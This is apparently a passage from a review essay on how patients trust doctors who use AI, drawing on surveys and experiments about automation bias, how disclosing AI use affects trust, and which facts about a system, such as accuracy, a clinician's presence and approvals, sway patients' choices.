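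*Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (Kirchberger, 2026) found a similar fear in the United States. Of 524 adults surveyed in November 2025, 81.1% were very or extremely concerned that future doctors might rely too much on AI. The question probably drew out more concern than people would have expressed unprompted, because it described doctors who accept AI's results "without critically questioning" them, which hardly anyone would welcome.

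Kirchberger also asked which approach people would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor working alone, while 26.7% chose a doctor who diagnoses first and then consults AI, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor reviews. As in Germany, people who wanted AI involved strongly preferred the doctor to go first. The majority for a doctor alone is harder to reconcile with the international hospital survey, in which most patients wanted a doctor and an AI to diagnose together, but Kirchberger did not ask people to assume that the AI was as accurate as doctors.

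Kirchberger's sample is also weak evidence about Americans in general. The participants came from an opt-in panel, and about two-thirds were men. About 91% described how their doctor had reacted when they brought up information from AI, but only a little over a third of the people in Pew's larger survey had used a chatbot for health, so some of Kirchberger's participants probably described conversations that never happened.

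How much patients care about the clinician's role may also depend on the kind of care. Duong, Plage and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Perspectives on Trust in and Benefits of Artificial Intelligence*, held workshops with 34 people in Queensland, Australia. Participants placed themselves on a grid to show how much trust and benefit they saw in four scenarios, then discussed their positions. Prompt and accurate results mattered most to them in short-term care, while their relationship with clinicians and the rules on data and responsibility became more important in long-term care.

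The participants wanted clinicians to control the AI and make the final decision. One compared consulting AI to asking a colleague, whose opinion the doctor could reject. Another would simply accept a diagnosis that the doctor had based on an AI's output. Trust fell from 5.1 to 4.4 out of 7 between the two long-term scenarios, but the scenarios differed in transparency, data use and the organisations involved, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of these. The participants' reasoning is more useful than the scores, and suggests that someone with a chronic illness may want to know more about how the clinic uses AI than someone in an emergency department does.

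### When the doctor and the AI disagree

In the German consultations, no one mentioned whether the doctor and the AI agreed. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) studied reactions to such agreement and disagreement in an experiment, *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*. They asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a lung cancer screening scan and randomly assigned them to one of four sets of results. A low-risk reading meant a 1–2% chance of cancer and advice to repeat the scan in six months, while a medium-risk reading meant a 5–15% chance and advice to have more tests immediately.

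| AI's reading | Radiologist's reading | Agreement with radiologist's advice (out of 6) | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low risk | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Low risk | Medium risk | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Medium risk | Low risk | 4.01 | 47.9% |

The radiologist described the same harmless-looking nodule and gave the same advice in three of the four versions. An AI assessment that matched the radiologist's made no difference to how people responded, but one that indicated more danger cut the share who followed the advice by about 15 percentage points. It also lowered people's rating of the radiologist from about 7.5 to 6.8 out of 10.

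When the radiologist's assessment of the danger was higher than the AI's, participants followed the radiologist as often as if there had been no AI, so they did not simply trust the AI more. Most seem to have favored the recommendation for more testing, and 37% wanted immediate tests even when a radiologist alone advised waiting. The 40% of participants who generally prefer to have everything possible done disagreed most strongly with a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI.

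The German participants wanted doctors to think independently of the AI, but a doctor who does so will sometimes overrule it. The lung experiment suggests that patients will think less of a doctor who overrules the AI when this leads to fewer tests. A radiologist who expects this reaction has a reason to order unnecessary tests or keep quiet about the disagreement. Keeping quiet would protect the patient's trust but withhold a fact that changes what some patients choose. The experiment did not specify whether the radiologist or the AI was right, so it cannot show whether the people who lost confidence were justified.

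A real patient could at least ask the radiologist to explain. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* studied people who had consulted AI themselves. When their doctor disagreed with the AI, most asked for clarification, reread the AI's answer in light of the doctor's explanation, or saw another doctor, and few sided with the AI. People in this study also took agreement between the doctor and the AI as independent confirmation, which the lung experiment's participants did not appear to do.

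### Doctors who used earlier computer aids

Patients rated doctors lower for using computers well before hospitals had modern AI. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments with students, 74 patients in a clinic waiting room and 131 medical students. Participants read about a doctor assessing a problem such as a possible ankle fracture, with or without a computer aid. In every experiment, they rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability. They still rated doctors who used the aid lower when told that a prestigious medical centre had developed it.

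These doctors may have looked less able because they needed help at all. Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, tested this by comparing a computer aid with advice from an expert colleague. People rated the unaided doctor above the one who used the computer, but not above the one who asked the colleague. They therefore objected to the doctor's use of a computer, not to seeking advice. This is an early example of the *AI-use penalty*, the lower rating people give a clinician who is said to use AI.

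In a later British experiment, *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, participants were more satisfied with doctors who followed a computer aid's advice than with doctors who did not. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the two sets of experiments measured different things. Arkes and colleagues asked about diagnostic ability, and a doctor who reached the same diagnosis unaided looked more skilled. The British participants rated their satisfaction and whether they would recommend the doctor, which may reflect how thorough and safe the doctor seemed. Patients can therefore be glad that a doctor used an aid even if they think the doctor less skilled for using it.

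The outcome also affects how people judge the doctor. The British paper cites work by Pezzo and Pezzo in which people viewed a doctor who followed an aid more favourably than one without an aid when a missed diagnosis harmed the patient, but less favourably when the patient recovered. Following the aid apparently reduced both the blame for failure and the credit for success.

More recent studies again find that the reaction depends on the situation. In *The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, a Dutch experiment, people rated doctors who used decision support lower on competence and integrity in a high-risk case but not in a low-risk one. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* (Esmaeilzadeh, Mirzaei and Dharanikota, 2021) surveyed 634 US adults and found that they had concerns about AI even when it only advised a doctor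 who made the decision.

### Does a doctor's check catch the AI's errors?

A clinic could tell patients that a doctor checks every result. This would probably calm these fears, because patients give great weight to a clinician's presence. The statement accurately tells them who is responsible, but it also implies that the doctor would notice if the AI were wrong. Doctors often miss these errors, partly because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept automated advice and discount information that contradicts it.

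In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build the radiologists' confidence, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to clinics because the AI was simulated and the researchers decided how often it would be wrong.

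Such figures also need to be compared with doctors' unaided results, because some cases are hard for both doctors and software. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. In 120 readings where the AI displayed a wrong result, the pathologists were right only 26 times (21.7%). They gave the same wrong answer as the AI 93 times, but in 81 of those readings they had also been wrong without it, so the AI's error seems to have replaced a correct diagnosis in only 12. Across all 5,264 readings with AI, 477 diagnoses were wrong without AI but correct with it.

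The pathologists made better diagnoses with the AI even though they rarely caught its mistakes. A patient would be right to want both the doctor and the AI involved, but not to assume that the doctor will catch most of the AI's errors.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) found a similar mix of benefit and risk. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 consultations with simulated patients. The AI made suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. One of the doctor's top three diagnoses was correct in 74.6% of consultations when the suggestions were visible and 62.3% when they were hidden. When the AI was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in an estimated 55.8% of cases if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% if they could not, though this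 difference could be due to chance. One author works for the company that makes the software.

Clinicians may check an AI's output less carefully when they are busy, because checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction required extra work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts abandoned correct first judgements after wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to worsen their effect on performance. The risk that the German participant pictured, of a stressed doctor passing on the AI's answer, is therefore plausible.

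Doctors do not necessarily learn from seeing an AI fail. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians used an AI that wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. The physicians then treated the patients and saw the results, which showed that all of them were equally sensitive, but they struggled to learn that the AI was wrong.

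Clinicians' scepticism gives only partial protection against wrong AI recommendations. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. Over-reliance is not universal, and specialists working in their own field may resist it better.

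Doctors can also overrule an AI that is right. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. They rejected the recommendation in 104 of the 499 cases where it differed from their own diagnosis, and were correct in only 33 of those they rejected. Overall, 384 wrong diagnoses became correct after they saw the AI's recommendation, while 46 correct ones became wrong. With a good system, overruling the AI may often be a mistake, even if patients find it comforting that a doctor can do so.

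Most of this evidence comes from experiments, and doctors may behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial, in ordinary care, of a chatbot that helps patients prepare to see a specialist. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors, so there was no sign that the doctors had copied its assessments. The trial does not show whether they would have noticed a mistake in those assessments.

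Hospitals could instead hide the AI's output when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 US clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy partly recovered when the researchers withheld inaccurate predictions, but they became more likely to not treat patients who needed treatment. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

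### Is it safer for the doctor to judge first?

Patients prefer the doctor to judge first, and Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which an initial judgement reduced over-reliance. It is less clear whether this order also improves diagnosis. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US doctors to consult an adapted version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own view of difficult cases. Doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 85% on average, and those who judged first scored 82% after consulting it. This difference could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors without AI (75%). On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, doctors who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who judged first.

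The patients may still be right. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so relying on it heavily was a good strategy in these cases. An initial judgement is most useful when the AI is wrong, and an average score reveals little about those cases. A hospital may therefore have to choose between an order that usually produces slightly better results and one that gives some protection when the AI is wrong.

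The trial also found a weakness in treating AI as a second opinion. Doctors who judged the case before using the chatbot then pasted both the case and their answers into it. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but its analysis showed signs of following them. Agreement between a doctor and a chatbot that was given the doctor's answer is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have not discussed the case. A patient who hears that "the AI agreed" would need to know whether the AI had been given the doctor's answer.

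Hospitals could give patients a more useful assurance by measuring how often the doctor and the AI are right when they work together. In 2021, regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain made the performance of the "human-AI team" one of their guiding principles for medical software, as Madanay and colleagues note. This figure would reflect the errors the doctor misses and the correct results the doctor overrules, so patients would not have to guess how well the checking works.

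## Does telling patients that AI was used raise or lower their trust?

In most experiments, people who learn only that a doctor uses AI trust the doctor less. The size of the drop depends on what kind of AI they picture and what they would have assumed if nobody had mentioned it. The drop is clearest in online studies of imaginary doctors, while two studies of hospital patients found little or no overall difference.

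### Three experiments on a bare mention of AI

In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and thinking of seeing "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI. The other three groups each read a different description of how much the doctor used AI to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments: not at all, moderately or extensively. Participants then said how likely they were to seek the doctor's help, and the researchers converted their answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

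The average score was 0.63 for the doctor who did not use AI, 0.50 when nobody mentioned AI, 0.34 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use. People reacted mainly to whether the doctor used AI, and much less to how much. The two groups who read that the doctor used AI scored about 0.9 standard deviations below the other two, a large effect. Lower trust in the doctor as a professional statistically accounted for about two-thirds of this difference.

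Supporters of all parties reacted alike, although Chen and Cui had predicted that Republicans would object more. Reactions were also similar across ages, genders and education levels. People who often used AI themselves penalised the doctor less. Those who claimed to know a lot about AI seemed to penalise the doctor more. Chen and Cui suggest several explanations, but the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08).

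In January 2025, Reis, Reis and Kunde showed 1,276 US adults made-up advertisements for family doctors (*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). One version did not mention AI, and the others stated that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives average ratings out of 5.

| Rating | AI not mentioned | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
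|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

These drops are small, with *d* between 0.16 and 0.41, and doctors who used AI still scored above the midpoint of the scale on every measure. Most surprisingly, people rated doctors who used AI for administration as less competent and less empathetic, although using software for paperwork is little evidence of how well a doctor diagnoses illness or listens to patients. The three kinds of use did not differ significantly.

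*Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run in November 2025 with 1,030 US adults who believed they were helping with market research. This time the advertisements stated either that the practice used AI for diagnosis and treatment or that it never did. Participants rated doctors who used AI as less warm and less competent. They were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors, follow their treatment plans or recommend them to a friend, and would not travel as far, wait as long or pay as much for a consultation.

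The effects in the 2026 paper, converted to *d*, are roughly 0.4 for warmth, 0.5 for competence and 0.6 for willingness to book. They look larger than those from January 2025, but this does not show that attitudes have become more negative, because the comparison was with a doctor who had ruled out AI rather than one who had not mentioned it. Each person also rated three advertisements, and averaging several ratings reduces random variation, which raises *d*.

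The doctor's age, gender and race made no clear difference to the AI-use penalty, but participants under 45 penalised AI use more than older participants on almost every measure. The researchers suggest that younger people may know more about AI's limitations. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and Chen and Cui found no difference by age. If later studies confirm the result, there will be less reason to expect the penalty to disappear as people who grew up with AI replace those who did not.

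### What people assume when nobody mentions AI

A doctor who uses AI can disclose it or say nothing, but cannot honestly claim never to use it. The loss of trust from disclosure should therefore be measured against saying nothing. In Chen and Cui's experiment, that loss was about 0.18 (0.50 minus an average of 0.32 for the two groups with AI). The gap of 0.31 between a doctor who uses AI and one who has ruled it out overstates the loss.

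The score for the doctor who did not mention AI lies between the other scores, perhaps because people guessed. Suppose that they assumed some probability *p* that Doctor M used AI, and that their score was the corresponding mixture of 0.32 and 0.63:

0.32*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*) = 0.50

Solving this gives *p* = 0.13 ÷ 0.31, or about 42%. This is a modeled estimate rather than a finding, because the researchers did not ask participants what they had assumed. It also assumes that people would give the same score, 0.63, to a doctor they privately believed did not use AI. A doctor who says they did not use AI may get a higher score for seeming careful or pleasantly old-fashioned. In that case the true probability would be lower, and it could be zero if people who read nothing about AI never thought of it.

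Some evidence suggests that people guess whether AI was used when they aren't told. The uncertainty in the Pew survey by Yam and colleagues showed that many patients have no firm belief to rely on. The 2026 experiment by Reis and colleagues used the "never" version because people might make different assumptions about an advertisement that did not mention AI. Outside medicine, *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study in which people speculated about who had written research abstracts that had no AI disclosure, while a disclosure ended the speculation and increased trust. Suspicion alone can also do harm. *Generative AI as Third Agent* cites an experiment on automated "smart replies" in which people who thought their conversation partner was using AI found that partner less cooperative.

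If the model is roughly right, disclosing AI use will lower a doctor's score by less as AI becomes more common. If patients assumed an 80% chance that any doctor used AI, a doctor who said nothing would score about 0.38, and one who disclosed using AI would score only 0.06 lower. Doctors who did not use AI would gain more by saying so (0.25 instead of 0.13). If many of them did, patients could reasonably conclude that a doctor who said nothing was using AI.

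### Why a bare mention lowers trust

Patients judge doctors and systems by what they can see. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe this process in their trustworthiness assessment model, which calls each piece of evidence a *cue*. A judgement is accurate if relevant cues are available and the person notices them and weighs them correctly. A system's measured performance is a more relevant cue than its brand's popularity. Some cues are misleading. For example, a human-like design can make people trust a system more, but a system that works badly can have the same design.

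Reis and colleagues (2026) take an idea from Schlicker and colleagues about how people judge AI systems and apply it to doctors. Someone looking at an advertisement knows almost nothing about the doctor's skill or motives, so a statement about AI stands out. They may infer that the doctor hands over part of the thinking to a machine because the doctor lacks expertise or doesn't care enough about patients. This would explain why ratings of both competence and warmth fell. The researchers did not measure what participants inferred, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

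On this account, patients easily notice the cue "uses AI" and weigh it heavily, although it doesn't show whether the software is good or whether the doctor checks it. Even a good system can deserve different amounts of trust from different patients. Schlicker and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer system that is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient who both require 90% accuracy should reach opposite conclusions about the system, but neither could reach the right one after hearing only that the doctor uses AI. A bare disclosure therefore cannot calibrate trust, because it gives patients no reason to trust a doctor with an excellent system more than a doctor with a poor one.

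Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, who study trust in organisations, offer a different explanation in EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*. They argue that people expect professionals to rely on their own skill and regard AI as a departure from that norm. If so, people would see its use as improper even if the work was good. This could explain why people penalised doctors for using AI in administration, which has little to do with medical skill. But Schilke and Reimann also found a smaller penalty among people who consider AI accurate, which suggests that expectations about quality matter too.

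Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by telling participants that a doctor who uses AI has an outstanding diagnostic record. If people had inferred the doctor's skill from the use of AI, they could now judge it by the record, and most of the penalty should disappear. Much of the penalty should remain if they thought using AI was improper.

### Would real patients react in the same way?

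All three experiments recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and asked them about doctors they had never met. Someone who has seen the same doctor for ten years has much better evidence of that doctor's skill than one line about AI. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker when people have this kind of richer information. An advertisement also presents AI as a selling point, which may put people off more than a doctor mentioning it in passing.

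The descriptions also gave people little reason to welcome the AI, since they mentioned no benefit such as fewer missed cancers or a quicker result. Chen and Cui used ChatGPT as their example. Many people know it as a general-purpose chatbot, and Chen and Cui suggest that patients may doubt the judgement of a doctor who relies on one. This may partly explain why they found a larger effect than Reis and colleagues did in 2025. Compared with not mentioning AI, mentioning it lowered the intention to seek help by about 0.6 standard deviations in Chen and Cui's experiment and willingness to make an appointment by at most 0.41 in the Reis experiment. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the wording may not account for the whole gap.

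The penalty may be larger than measured, because people who sign up for online research are probably more comfortable with technology than the average patient. The participants in the 2026 experiment had fairly positive attitudes towards AI, so Chen and Cui argue that the wider public may object even more than their participants did.

In *Patients' perception towards large language models in otorhinolaryngology, head and neck surgery*, Buhr, Blaikie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 ear, nose and throat patients at a university hospital in Mainz, Germany, in the second half of 2025. Only 19 of those invited declined. The patients rated their confidence in recommendations on a six-point scale. The median was 5 for doctors, 5 for doctors supported by a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) and 2 for a language model alone.

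Medians can hide differences. The middle half of the ratings ran from 5 to 6 for doctors alone and from 4 to 6 for doctors with a language model, but that difference was not statistically significant. Each patient also rated all three sources, so patients may have rated a doctor with a language model more highly because they were comparing it with a language model alone. Most importantly, these patients gave opinions about doctors using language models in general. Their own doctors had not told them anything about using AI, so the survey is only indirect evidence about disclosure.

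*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust*, the Dutch experiment, provides a stronger comparison because it randomly assigned 398 current and former hospital patients to read about a doctor working with or without decision-support software. In the high-risk case, they imagined being the parents of a premature baby who might have sepsis. The doctor's median competence rating was 5.8 out of 7 without the software and 5.6 with it, and the median integrity rating was 6.3 without it and 6.0 with it. Chance could explain both differences. The low-risk case, about rheumatoid arthritis, produced no difference.

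Women reacted differently from men in the Dutch high-risk case. With the software, their median rating fell from 6.0 to 5.4 for competence and from 6.5 to 5.8 for integrity, and both differences were statistically significant. However, Chen and Cui found no such difference between women and men, and a result from one subgroup in one case may not replicate. The overall result also doesn't rule out a small drop in trust, since each group had only about 100 people. The data date from April 2019, before ChatGPT, and the software was a specialised hospital tool.

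In another experiment, reported in *In AI We Trust (or Don't)*, Bansal, Matta and Diaz-Ordonez (2025) gave scenarios to 655 people recruited online, who trusted a doctor more if the doctor was open about using AI. According to Semancik (2026), in *Transparency is vital for AI usage in health care, patient-provider relationship*, this openness included discussing how the doctor used AI and how far the doctor relied on it for a diagnosis.

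This result is compatible with the advertisement studies. Those studies compared a doctor who uses AI with one who does not use it or does not mention it, while Bansal and colleagues looked at how much a doctor explains about using AI. A doctor could lose trust by using AI and recover some of it by explaining how. The German eye-clinic experiments are consistent with this, since doctors who used AI only to highlight features of an image were trusted about as much as doctors without AI, or slightly more.

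Bansal and colleagues also found that trust stayed level or fell when the AI was more accurate. Bansal suggests that people fear doctors will stop thinking for themselves if the software is very good. That fear may be reasonable, but the result is troubling because calibrated trust would rise with accuracy. In contrast, University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports that better performance made US adults more likely to trust and choose medical AI.

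Evidence from ordinary care is harder to interpret, partly because patients often do not know that AI is being used. In *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, three ophthalmologists who had used AI in their clinics said it ran in the background without patients knowing. Another doctor in that study thought that, with the right explanation, AI could give patients "an added sense of security". The ACCESS trial showed that patients can accept an AI eye examination, but it compared methods of examination and did not vary whether patients were told about the software.

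### Patients ask for disclosure but penalise doctors who disclose

Most Americans want to be told about AI in their care, which is consistent with the experiments in which disclosure lowered trust. People often want information because it might change their opinion. For instance, a patient may want to know whether a drug company pays their doctor, and trust the doctor's prescriptions less if it does. A drop in trust after disclosure therefore doesn't mean that patients were wrong to ask.

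Doctors who tell patients they use AI can lose them to doctors who use the same software without saying so. A rule requiring every doctor to disclose AI use would remove that advantage, although doctors who don't use AI would still have an advantage over those who do. Disclosure might still lower trust under such a rule, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

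The same tension appears outside medicine. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. About two-thirds said they preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option of opening more details. The researchers concluded that readers face a trade-off between wanting transparency and trusting the news, though some forms of disclosure did not reduce trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) cites other studies in which disclosure lowered trust in news, but reports mixed effects in advertising. It also notes that focus group participants wanted more than a bare label when AI had done much of the work.

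A clinic could do the same and give everyone a short statement, with details for patients who ask. This would respect the wishes of patients like the man in Liège who did not want to hear about his doctor's tools. It is unclear whether this would also reduce the penalty, because patients who didn't ask would get only a bare disclosure.

### When patients find out for themselves

Keeping quiet about AI protects a doctor's reputation only until patients find out. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after the designers disclosed using AI. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the AI's output, did not prevent the drop. But trust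 fell most when someone else exposed the AI use.

A doctor who cared only about being trusted would therefore have to weigh a certain small loss of trust from disclosure against a possible large one from being found out. If, for illustration, exposure reduced trust twice as much as disclosure, keeping quiet would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure was below 50%. The chance might be well below that for one doctor who occasionally consults a chatbot. It probably isn't for a hospital that runs the same software on thousands of patients for years, and a single news report could reach all of those patients at once. This calculation leaves out any duty to tell patients, which does not depend on whether they would find out.

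How far these results apply to medicine is uncertain, since the experiments covered work such as grading, job applications and design. The closest evidence from health care concerns psychotherapy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* warns that therapists often use AI without telling clients, including for notes, and that many think informed consent doesn't cover administrative tools. According to the paper, clients sometimes find out by accident, and the concealment can seriously damage the relationship. Therapy may be an extreme case, however, because a client who learns that a therapist has entered private conversations into a chatbot has also lost privacy. Software that grades retinal photographs would not usually expose anything so personal.

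*Generative AI as Third Agent* mentions a patient who was disappointed to learn that she had been communicating with a chatbot rather than a human provider. She was mistaken about whom she was talking to, which is more serious than not knowing that a doctor had consulted software. The paper treats the effects of disclosing or concealing AI in health care as open questions.

There is still good reason to expect that in medicine, too, the use of AI damages trust more when patients learn about it from someone other than their doctor. Either way, patients may revise their opinion of the doctor's skill or concern, but those who hear about it from someone else may also start to doubt the doctor's honesty and wonder what else the doctor has left out.

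## Which facts about a system make patients more willing to trust it?

Patients tend to trust a doctor less if the doctor says only "I use AI", but a clinic can add facts about the system, such as its accuracy and who has approved it. The rash experiment by Bracic and colleagues compared several of these facts. Each of the 3,000 participants chose between pairs of visits and rated 12 visits from 1 to 5 for how much they would trust the diagnosis. All the visits used AI and cost the same. The table shows how much each fact changed the chance that people chose a visit, averaged over the other facts.

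| Fact about the visit | Compared with | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 (31.0–33.9) |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 (23.4–26.2) |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 (17.7–20.5) |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 (17.3–19.5) |
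| Representative training data | No information | 11.9 (10.6–13.1) |
| FDA approval | No approval | 11.1 (10.1–12.1) |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 11.1 (10.1–12.1) |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 7.8 (6.8–8.8) |
| Training data mostly from wealthy white men | No information | No significant difference |

Since people had to pick one visit from each pair, the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. People chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time. The Mayo Clinic, a famous US medical centre, represented national laboratories that could test medical AI in future.

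The trust ratings followed almost the same pattern as the choices. When participants explained their first choice in their own words, they mentioned the AI's performance (25.7%) and the clinician (22.7%) most often. Women trusted the visits less than men did overall, but the facts affected both groups about equally.

### How much performance counts

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, but that depends on the fact that they included an AI worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly offer. More than half of the 32.5-point effect of performance comes from replacing that AI with one as good as a general practitioner. Going from there to an AI better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, which is less than the effect of a clinician's presence. A hospital choosing between two decent systems might therefore reassure patients more by keeping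 a clinician in the room than by buying the better system.

Adding the weights gives a rough comparison of whole visits. A visit with a clinician and an AI as good as a general practitioner scores 37.5 (18.4 + 19.1), while a visit with no clinician and an AI better than a specialist scores 32.5. If the visits were otherwise alike, about 55 of every 100 people would choose the one with the clinician.

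This calculation assumes that a clinician adds as many points beside a mediocre AI as beside an excellent one. The published averages cannot show whether that is true. If a clinician added less than 13.4 points beside the weaker AI, most people would choose the better AI on its own. But a clinician could also add more beside the weaker AI than beside the better one, because the weaker AI makes more errors to catch.

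Other evidence also suggests that patients want a clinician involved. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which patients were more open to AI making decisions about their care than clinicians assumed, provided that people oversaw it. Bracic and colleagues see a drawback in this preference, because AI could help most in places with few doctors, where a clinic may be unable to provide a clinician alongside it.

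*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 27 studies of this kind, found that effectiveness carried the most weight in 17 of 30 uses of medical AI. According to the review, a feature's weight depends on how much the options differ on that feature, as in the Danish and Singaporean experiments. In one study, accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% while waiting time varied by only half an hour, so accuracy could affect choices more.

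### Bad news about training data

Participants who read that the AI had learned from "a disproportionately white, male, and wealthy dataset" were about as willing to choose the visit as those who read nothing about the data, even though an AI that has learned mainly from one group's data may work less well for others. The experiment was large enough that it would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points.

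Participants who read nothing about the data may have assumed it was unrepresentative. That would be reasonable, because Bracic and colleagues note that developers often use unrepresentative datasets. Alternatively, participants who were told the data was unrepresentative may have disliked it but given the clinic credit for admitting the problem. Some may not have seen why the data mattered, and chosen "representative" data because it sounded good.

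Opposite reactions could also have cancelled out. A wealthy white man might take the statement as good news about his own diagnosis, while a Black woman might take it as a warning. Results were similar for men and women, which makes it less likely that differences by sex cancelled out, but race and income could still have mattered. Researchers could start to separate these explanations by asking people what they assume about the data when nobody mentions it.

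These results suggest that a clinic that admits to skewed training data would lose no more patients than one that says nothing about it. But the admission may not help patients. AI systems that diagnose skin conditions can be less accurate on some skin tones, so a patient with dark skin has good reason to be cautious about one trained mostly on white people. Patients won't be warned by the admission if they don't understand it, and they will learn nothing new from it if they already assumed the data was skewed.

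Reassurance about bias may also have little effect. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, surveyed 2,675 US adults in early 2021. Participants imagined they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and chose between a specialist doctor and an AI clinic. Some read that human doctors can have racial or financial biases but that the developers had designed and tested the AI to avoid them. Neither assurance significantly affected the choice. This conflicts with the earlier evidence that drawing attention to bias can reduce resistance to AI, though participants may not have believed an assurance given without figures.

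### A recommendation from the patient's own doctor

In the survey by Robertson and colleagues, 47.1% of participants chose the AI clinic, after weighting to match the US population. They were more likely to choose it if their family doctor said that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists (odds ratio 1.48) or nudged them towards the AI clinic (1.25). If 45 of every 100 people would otherwise choose the AI clinic, these ratios imply that about 55 would choose it after hearing about its accuracy and about 51 after the nudge.

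In the nudge, the doctor said that they had been recommending the AI clinic to all their patients and that the nurse had already confirmed available appointments, whereas seeing the specialist would take a referral. So some participants may have followed the doctor's judgement and others the easier route. The doctor also made the accuracy statement, so its effect may partly reflect trust in the doctor.

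Participants were also more likely to choose the AI clinic if a trained counsellor would interview them for 45 minutes about their lifestyle, values and goals (1.27). Describing the AI's advice as tailored to 36 of their measurements and attributes made no significant difference. In the experiments on uniqueness neglect, by contrast, describing AI care as personalised removed the resistance to it. Perhaps the counsellor helped because people wanted someone to listen to them.

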